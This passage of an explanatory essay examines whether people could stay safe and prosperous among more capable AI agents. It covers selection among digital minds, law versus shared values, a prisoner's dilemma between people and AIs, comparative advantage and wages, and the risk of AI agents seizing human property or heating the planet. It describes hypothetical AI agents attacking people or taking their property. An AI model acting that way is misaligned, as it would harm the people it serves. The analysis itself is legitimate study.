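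One objection is that humanity has never had much control over its future. It's true that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering across most of the world. But people could survive changes like this because farms, and later factories, couldn't run without human workers.

Nick Bostrom raised a more extreme possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If digital minds compete without limits, and music, play or even consciousness uses resources that could go towards making copies, minds that give these things up might replace the rest. The result could be a technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody has a life worth living. Bostrom argued that if competition leads there, only a singleton could prevent it. The selection argument, by contrast, relies on competition to prevent a singleton.

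How quickly competition removes a trait depends on how much the trait slows growth. Suppose minds that reinvest everything grow by 30 log points a year, and music lovers spend 1% of their income on music. The music lovers would grow 0.3 points a year more slowly, so they would take about 1,500 years to fall from half the population to 1%. If consciousness slowed a mind's growth by 10%, the same fall would take about 150 years. Nobody knows how large the real effects would be.

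Patient minds could also postpone the music and grow as fast as their competitors in the meantime. That works only if the competition eventually ends or the law protects what they have saved.

### Relying on law

Hanson would rather rely on the law than on AI having the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would probably care more about low prices and safety from theft than about how its citizens answer surveys on values. He thinks people should approach a world of far more capable robots the same way. If the robots use the same system of law with people as with each other, people could live comfortably on what they own.

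*Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between very different people. Each side only needs to know what to expect from the other.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, similarly argues that trying to take over the world is risky, while capable AIs could become far richer than people by selling their work. People would then be no threat to them, so the AIs would gain little by killing people. Barnett also doubts that all AIs would unite against humanity, since they would have conflicts with one another. But he worries that wars between AIs could kill a great many people, even if nobody intended it.

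But AI agents might not need the same kind of law as people. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a lecture, points out that people value general rules partly because they can't process much information, have biases, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value such rules, and might prefer private agreements that people could neither understand nor join.

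Even good laws might leave people worse off than shared values would. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares the gains from trading with the world economy to living in one whose greatest wish is to please you. Good values would clearly be better if people could get them, but law is more useful for dealing with agents whose values people can't check.

### A way out of the prisoner's dilemma

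Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma arises because people can switch off an AI they distrust, and today's law doesn't let an AI keep what it earns. The table illustrates the dilemma with invented payoffs. Each cell lists the payoff for people first and for AIs second.

| | AIs stay peaceful | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

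If the AIs stay peaceful, people get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AIs attack, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. So whatever the AIs do, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade, and they would lose those gains by fighting. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace to 6, and attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, peace becomes the better choice as long as the other side is peaceful.

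War remains possible, because the best response to an attack is still to fight. With these numbers, each side does better by staying peaceful only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. Rights alone may not create that much trust. A long series of small deals could help build it, since each side would risk little in each one.

This solution also depends on people having something to offer. If trade raised the AIs' payoff from peace by only 1, they would get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking peaceful people, so they would do better by attacking. They might also have grown richer through trade before they attacked. Better weapons could also make attacking the better choice by raising its payoff.

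Competition could make peace more stable if some AIs earned a lot from dealing with people, because those AIs would have a reason to stop others from attacking. But AIs that earned nothing from people might prefer to join the attackers.

### What people could still earn

Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This gives economists a standard reason to expect that people would always have something to offer.

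Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 1,000 parts, while a person can write one report or make two parts. Each report the machine writes means ten fewer parts, while each report the person writes means only two fewer. If the person writes a report and trades it to the machine's owner for six parts, the person gets six parts for an hour's work instead of two, and the owner ends up with four more parts than if the machine had written the report.

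So trade is still worthwhile, but the person can never get more than ten parts for a report, because at a higher price the machine's owner would have the machine write it. The principle doesn't guarantee that ten parts will buy enough to live on.

The same limit applies to wages. If a machine can do an hour of human work for 10 cents, nobody who can hire the machine has a financial reason to pay a person more than 10 cents for that hour. Someone who worked 12 hours a day would earn at most $1.20. If a day's food cost $3, buying it would take at least 30 hours of work.

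AI could make food cheaper too. If a day's food fell to 50 cents, five hours of work would pay for it. But growing food takes land, water and energy, which AI companies may want for other purposes, so food could stay expensive even if the labour to produce it became almost free.

Scarce chips could keep wages high for a while. The 10 cents has to cover whatever the machine could earn doing something else. An owner who could earn $50 an hour by using the machine for research wouldn't rent it out for 10 cents, so a person who did the other work might still earn almost $50 an hour. That protection would weaken as companies built more chips. If an hour of machine work cost $30 today and the price halved every year, it would fall below 10 cents in a little over eight years.

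Some customers would still pay extra for a human nurse, priest or musician. This demand could employ many people, but the customers would need an income. If machines did almost everything else, much of that income would have to come from property.

### Living off property

Unlike horses, which couldn't buy farmland before motor vehicles replaced them, people already own land, houses and shares. Someone who owns a farm can eat even if wages fall to 10 cents. If AI made the economy grow quickly, owners could become very rich without working.

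AI agents might still overtake people by saving more. Suppose agents reinvest 99% of their returns and people reinvest 95%, with both earning the same rate. By the time the agents' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, people's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so it has fallen by less than a third relative to the agents' wealth. Christiano uses similar numbers to argue that this kind of competition works very slowly.

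People who spend more fall behind much faster. If they reinvest only half of their returns, their wealth grows about 105-fold over the same period, but the ratio of their wealth to the agents' wealth falls to about 1% of its starting value.

People could probably afford plenty of manufactured goods. But land is limited, and if rents rose as fast as the AI agents' wealth, people who rented their homes could afford only about 1% as much land as before. *Seek Peace, Not Values* lists being outbid by the rich as a fear that remains even when everyone keeps the peace.

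Many people have little to invest. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. They would need gifts, pensions or payments funded by taxes. To get those payments, they would need political influence, which they could lose as governments came to depend less on their work.

Owners would also need AI agents to keep respecting their property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that a creature strong enough to take people's property would seem to gain by doing so if the property, minus the cost of taking it, was worth more than anything people might produce with it. As AI became more productive, it could make better use of the property, so it would gain from theft more often.

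The fear of being the next target, which Hanson relies on, could deter AI agents from seizing everything people own. Let h be the share of all property that belongs to people, and let x be the extra risk that the agents later lose their own property because of the seizure. If they could win without a costly fight, seizing people's property would pay when

h > (1 − h) × x

If people own half of everything, the agents can expect to gain by seizing it unless doing so makes them certain to lose their own property. If people own 1%, an extra risk of just over 1% that the agents will lose their own property is enough to deter them. People's property might therefore be safer when they own a smaller share, which supports Barnett's view that powerful AIs could leave people alone without losing much.

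But x could be very small if the agents made an exception only for people. In the nineteenth century, the United States took most of the land that Native Americans still held, while white settlers' property stayed fairly secure. The settlers didn't have to fear losing their land next, because everyone could tell the two groups apart.

Barnett suggests a reason AI agents might not take people's property. Societies don't take the savings of people over 80, partly because younger people expect to grow old. AI agents might likewise expect newer models to make them obsolete, and so oppose taking property from anyone who was no longer productive. This would protect people only if the agents saw them as another obsolete generation. The agents could instead make a rule that protected only old AIs.

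### Damage nobody intends

Even perfectly secure property wouldn't protect people from every danger. An AI agent could leave farms and houses untouched and still harm their owners through a planetary-scale externality, such as a change to the air or the climate.

Waste heat is one example. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. Suppose energy use doubled every year for six years, matching Forethought's estimate for physical capital, and the extra energy came from nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet. The total would reach about 1,300 terawatts, or 2.5 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the net warming effect of all human activity by 2019. After two more years of doubling, the heat would be four times as great.

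Agents would have some reason to limit the warming, because computers need cooling. But they could tolerate conditions that would kill people or crops. They might even prefer air with less oxygen, since metal would rust more slowly.

Christiano doubts that keeping the Earth habitable would cost much relative to such an economy. Spending $10,000 a year on each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, less than 0.01% of an economy 10,000 times as large as today's. Even if limiting waste heat cost a hundred times as much, the economy could afford it. But each firm would still gain by letting the others pay.
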